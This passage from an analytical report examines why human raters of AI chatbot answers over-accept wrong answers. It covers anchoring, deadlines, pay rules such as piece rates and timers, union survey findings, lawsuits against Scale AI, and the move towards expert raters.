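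If the theory is right, anchoring should weaken as the stakes rise, but Enke and colleagues found that it didn't, even when they raised the bonus a hundredfold. Evidence about effort is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally depleted people moved less far from an anchor, as the theory predicts, but itself found no stronger anchoring among people woken at night. According to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, some studies found no sign of adjustment in standard anchoring tasks, where the experimenter supplies the number. Raters are also given the AI's answer, so the model of gradual adjustment may not describe what they do.

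The general idea could be right even if this account of anchoring is wrong. A habit that saves thought in most of life may work badly in a particular job, as trust in polished writing does when a language model's errors are polished too. The same rater can then be biased on the job and efficient in life generally. But anyone who calls a habit efficient has to specify the range of problems they mean, or the claim becomes as hard to refute as one that relies on an unmeasured cost.

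### Three places to go wrong

A rater who falls short of the benchmark may have a false belief about how often the AI errs, decide poorly whether to check given that belief, or misread what the check finds. Suppose a rater sees 100 wrong answers, all worth checking, and a full check uncovers 70% of errors. Each row of this invented example adds one more mistake.

| | Wrong answers checked | Errors caught | Over-acceptance rate |
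|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rater | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Underestimates the error rate, so checks less | 60 | 42 | 58% |
| Also skips some checks that seem worthwhile | 50 | 35 | 65% |
| Also explains away a fifth of the errors uncovered | 50 | 28 | 72% |

The final rate of 72% includes 30 percentage points that even the best rater couldn't avoid. The false belief adds 28 points, and the other two mistakes add 7 each, although the split would change somewhat if we added them in a different order.

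A researcher can detect false beliefs about the AI's accuracy by comparing raters' estimates of its error rate with the true rate. People who had just followed a chatbot's wrong answer were highly confident, which suggests they held such beliefs. Telling raters the true error rate may be enough to correct these beliefs without a bonus.

Poor decisions are harder to identify, because the researcher needs both the rater's own estimate of the error rate and a separate measurement of the cost of checking. If the rater who would do a check for 42 cents believes that 20% of answers are wrong and could earn $8 by catching an error, not checking is a mistake by the rater's own standards. The rater may never have considered checking, in which case a prompt at the right moment might help more than a larger reward.

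Researchers can isolate misreading by showing every rater the same evidence and comparing their verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists could see the X-ray, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants could see the dots, so their main difficulty was combining what they saw with the machine's output. Better incentives didn't solve that problem in either study. A bonus can lead raters to open a source, but they still need to know how to weigh it against the AI's argument.

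A rater who explains away the AI errors they find when checking will conclude that the AI is rarely wrong. They may then check too little, though that choice is sensible given what they believe.

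## What is known about real rating work

Raters have the least reason to check when checking takes a long time, deadlines are short and the job pays per task. Companies seldom publish these details, so most of the evidence comes from leaked guidelines, platforms' help pages, workers' accounts, a union survey and lawsuits. Short deadlines are common in these sources. Many raters earn an hourly wage, however, and whether it works like per-task pay depends on the rules attached to it.

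### Minutes per answer

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg article from July 2023, describes how people rated answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Documents that Bloomberg obtained show deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and at $14 an hour a rater would earn 70 cents in that time. The answers covered subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, and the workers had no specific expertise in them.

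Wen and colleagues' raters, who were carefully selected and better paid, also had three minutes and approved at least 41% of the wrong answers. The questions were about long passages, so that figure may not apply to Bard.

Google's guidelines allowed raters to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and the instructions for judging helpfulness included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this as verifiably incorrect but minor.

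If a buyer instructs raters to work quickly, the buyer has chosen to accept some errors in exchange for faster ratings. A rater who follows those instructions and approves an answer after a brief look is not deferring to the AI or shirking.

Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. It also said that ratings don't directly affect its models' output and that it has other ways to promote accuracy. That may explain some of the short deadlines. But the guidelines required raters to make sure that answers contained no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", so accuracy was at least part of the job.

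In September 2025, the Guardian reported that a timer for raters of Google's AI had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, for answers of about 500 words. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, which leaves 28 minutes for checking under the old limit and 13 under the new one. If finding an error takes ten minutes on average, as in the earlier invented example, a conscientious rater who used all of that time would still catch most errors under the new limit, but would miss 27% of them, up from 6%.

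The widest evidence on deadlines comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and held 15 follow-up interviews. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater described having five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, when the video could last three hours.

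### Who spoke, and what they could know

The union was organizing some of these workers while it ran the survey. It tested the questions on its own members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general. The respondents also included content moderators and writers, who don't all judge AI answers. For comparison, up to 12,000 contract workers work on Google's AI alone, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025).

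Bloomberg's account relies on six current workers, most unnamed because they feared losing their jobs. One who gave his name, Ed Stackhouse of Appen, had written to Congress that the pace of reviewing could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Appen dismissed him and five colleagues in June 2023 and reinstated them later that month. Stackhouse was advocating for a cause, but the deadlines and the sentence about fact checks come from documents rather than workers' testimony.

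None of these sources includes a count of the wrong answers raters approved, or a comparison of raters who had tight deadlines with similar raters who had generous ones. They show that raters are under pressure and that some of it comes from the buyer's own instructions, but not that the pressure causes over-acceptance. A rater who runs out of time may approve an answer, but may also reject it, skip it or take longer than allowed.

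### Losing the option to skip

Skipping a task is sensible when a rater can't check the answer in time, since it leaves somebody else to judge it. In the union's survey, more than 60% of respondents said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% said they did so often, every week.

Google restricted another reason for skipping tasks in December 2024. Android Authority quotes the old and new instructions from TechCrunch's report at the time. Previously, raters had to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new rule, they were to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the change came from Google and reached raters through GlobalLogic,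 an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. A rater with no scientific background could no longer skip a specialist question about cardiology.

The rule could be reasonable if Google wanted an ordinary reader's view of how clear an answer was and had specialists judge the rest. But if Google used the verdict to judge accuracy, the rule put raters in the position where checking is least worthwhile. If a rater who knows no cardiology finds only 10% of the errors in a 12-minute check, instead of the 70% in the earlier example, the break-even value rises from $28.57 to $200.

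### By the task or by the hour

Platforms that recruit raters use both hourly and per-task pay. Mindrift pays a fixed amount for each approved task. Its advertisements quote hourly figures, but these only describe how much work the company expects a task to take. In its example of a project quoted at $30 an hour, one person completes ten tasks in an hour and another completes three, so the first earns more than three times as much. Workers earn nothing for a task that expires before they submit it.

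Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, mostly uses hourly contracts. Software records the time worked, and each contract has a weekly maximum. The maximum limits a rater's total earnings but doesn't discourage checking, because an hour spent on one difficult answer pays as much as an hour of quick approvals.

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays by the hour or by the task, with hourly rates from $10 to $50. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 people who had worked for Outlier or its competitors. An on-screen timer recorded Outlier workers' work. Workers who reached the time limit could abandon the task or continue at a lower rate. If they still hadn't finished after a further period, they earned nothing for the task, although this didn't apply to every project.

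These rules have very different effects on a rater who wants to check. Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and each task has a target time of ten minutes. Reading and approving an answer takes three minutes, while reading and fully checking it takes 15. The table shows the rater's hourly earnings under each rule if another task is always waiting. The half rate is invented.

| What the rater earns money for | Approves every answer after 3 minutes | Checks every answer for 15 minutes |
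|---|---|---|
| All time worked | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Time worked, at half rate after ten minutes | $20.00 | $16.67 |
| Time worked, up to ten minutes | $20.00 | $13.33 |
| Ten minutes per task, however long it takes | $66.67 | $13.33 |
| Time worked, but nothing if the task takes over ten minutes | $20.00 | $0.00 |

The fourth rule works as a piece rate, so even the first minute of checking lowers a rater's hourly earnings. Under the third rule, raters can check for up to seven minutes without losing money, and each minute after that lowers their hourly earnings. The last rule also allows seven free minutes, but going over the limit costs raters more than it would under a piece rate, so a rater who isn't sure of finishing a check in time may do better not to start it.

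In the union's interviews, a rater at Telus, another company that supplies raters, described the third rule. If a task with a five-minute limit took ten minutes, the rater was paid for only five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, pay for that task would fall to $7 an hour.

Paying raters for all the time they work can also resemble a piece rate if slow raters lose their jobs. A worker for Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled a manager of Google rating projects warning staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A target for average time per task still gives raters some flexibility. With 20 tasks and a five-minute average, a rater who reads each answer in three minutes has 40 minutes left, enough to fully check the three most doubtful answers. A five-minute limit on each task would not leave enough time for any of those checks.

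The supply of tasks also affects what raters lose or gain by checking. About two thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for work, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. When no other task is available, a rater paid per task loses free time by checking but no pay, and a rater paid by the hour earns more by checking slowly. But if many raters are competing for the same tasks, finishing quickly may be the only way to get the next one. Outlier workers described this kind of competition to AlgorithmWatch's reporters.

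About four in five of the union's respondents were employees rather than independent contractors. The median wage was $14.60 an hour for part-time employees and $21 for full-time ones. For these employees, a pure piece-rate model would overstate what a rater loses by checking for a minute or two, though it may be roughly accurate once a check exceeds the target time.

### Disputes over unpaid time

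Outlier's rules have led to lawsuits. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour but used software to reduce or deny payment when work exceeded the time limit. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), he also claimed that workers had too little time to write safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

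Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The settlement covers people who worked for the company in California between December 2020 and February 2026. No court has ruled on the allegations about time limits, because the case never went to trial. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of the company in May 2025.

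An anonymous reviewer wrote in Glassdoor's *Pitiful pay and lack of tasks* (2025) that Outlier's tasks required comparing answers with outside sources, but that time spent on other websites was unpaid and made up about half of the work. One unverified review is weak evidence, but if the timer did work that way, checking would be the only unpaid part of the job, even on an hourly wage.

### What slow and inaccurate raters lose

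Companies also penalize inaccurate work, which gives raters a reason to check. Mindrift pays nothing for a task that fails its quality review, although some projects allow a second attempt. On a project priced at $30 an hour, a task expected to take 15 minutes would pay $7.50, and a 12-minute check would cost the rater $6 in lost time. If 20% of answers are wrong and the check finds 70% of errors, it would prevent a wrong approval 14% of the time, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval cost the rater more than about $43. Even if reviewers caught every wrong approval, the rater would lose only $7.50 on the task, so the check would be worthwhile only if the rater also feared losing future work.

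That fear is realistic. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. If a rater on a piece rate earned that much and the buyer audited 5% of tasks, a 12-minute check would be worthwhile if the penalty for each miss found in an audit were about $429, which is roughly what a week's unpaid suspension would take away.

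But the threat of suspension encourages checking only if raters know that wrong approvals lead to it. Half of the respondents called the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear. Speed often counts as well as accuracy. In the Bloomberg report, Stackhouse complained that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen handled performance reviews. A rater who is unsure whether speed or accuracy matters more could reasonably favor speed, because a timer records it on every task.

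A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told the union that raters had to be 97% accurate, though the written guidance didn't cover many of the answers they saw. If the company scored simple approvals and rejections, a rater who approved everything could meet that target only if at most 3% of the audited answers were wrong. But much rating uses scales on which reasonable people differ, and a high target may then reward raters for guessing what the reviewer thinks.

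Mercor's software takes screenshots to check whether people are working, and the company says a person reviews doubtful entries before removing any hours. Workers whose hours the company has to remove by hand should not expect to stay on the project. The monitoring discourages idling with the timer running, but a screenshot of a source page doesn't show whether the rater has read it.

### Asking a chatbot

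A rater short of time can ask another AI system whether an answer is right. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, gave the most specific account of this in an August 2025 interview with the media organization More Perfect Union, quoted in his union's report. He said that when raters didn't know something, they were told to "just ask Gemini" and move on after five minutes, rather than spend an hour on research. GlobalLogic ended his employment that month, according to HR Grapevine (2025), so he may have had a grievance, and no published document confirms his account.

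Other buyers forbid the practice. Mercor lists using AI tools on projects that prohibit them as a common reason for deducting hours. So it must have caught some people doing this, but it doesn't say how many, or whether they were rating answers or writing them.

Asking a chatbot to judge the answer saves a rater effort and doesn't always make the verdict worse. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right more often than their unaided raters. But if a rater uses Gemini to judge Gemini's answers, the two may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true. The buyer also gets no independent human judgement, though if Lauzon's account is accurate, his supervisors preferred losing that judgement to getting fewer verdicts.

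### The move towards experts

The jobs held by people in the union's survey are no longer typical of those on offer. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Buçinca and colleagues found their participants, closed for good on September 30, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

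Advertised rates vary widely and aren't the same as earnings. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the median for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. DataAnnotation, a large platform, says its pay starts at $20 an hour, and its advertisement for legal experts offers $50 to $60, with bonuses for high-quality work.

An expert can be worth the higher rate. Suppose a lawyer on $400 an hour needs three minutes to check a legal answer and finds 90% of errors, while a general rater on $20 an hour needs 12 minutes and finds 10%. If 20% of answers are wrong, each error caught costs the buyer $111 in checking time with the lawyer and $200 with the general rater. But if raters are paid per answer, the lawyer would lose $20 of working time on each check and the general rater only $4. Higher-paid raters therefore have more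 reason to hurry, unless the buyer also pays for the time spent checking.

Raters with expert qualifications aren't always given expert work. One worker with a PhD told the union that a company had recruited biologists and then, apart from one task, given them the same work as everyone else.

Experts also have more to lose from dismissal, which should make them more careful if they believe that good work will keep them employed. But *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) describes even the best-paid work as precarious. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of people $21 an hour and then offered them similar work at $16. The company attributed the decision to changes in the project's scope. Raters who expect the job to end regardless of how well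 they work have little reason to do unpaid checking to keep it.
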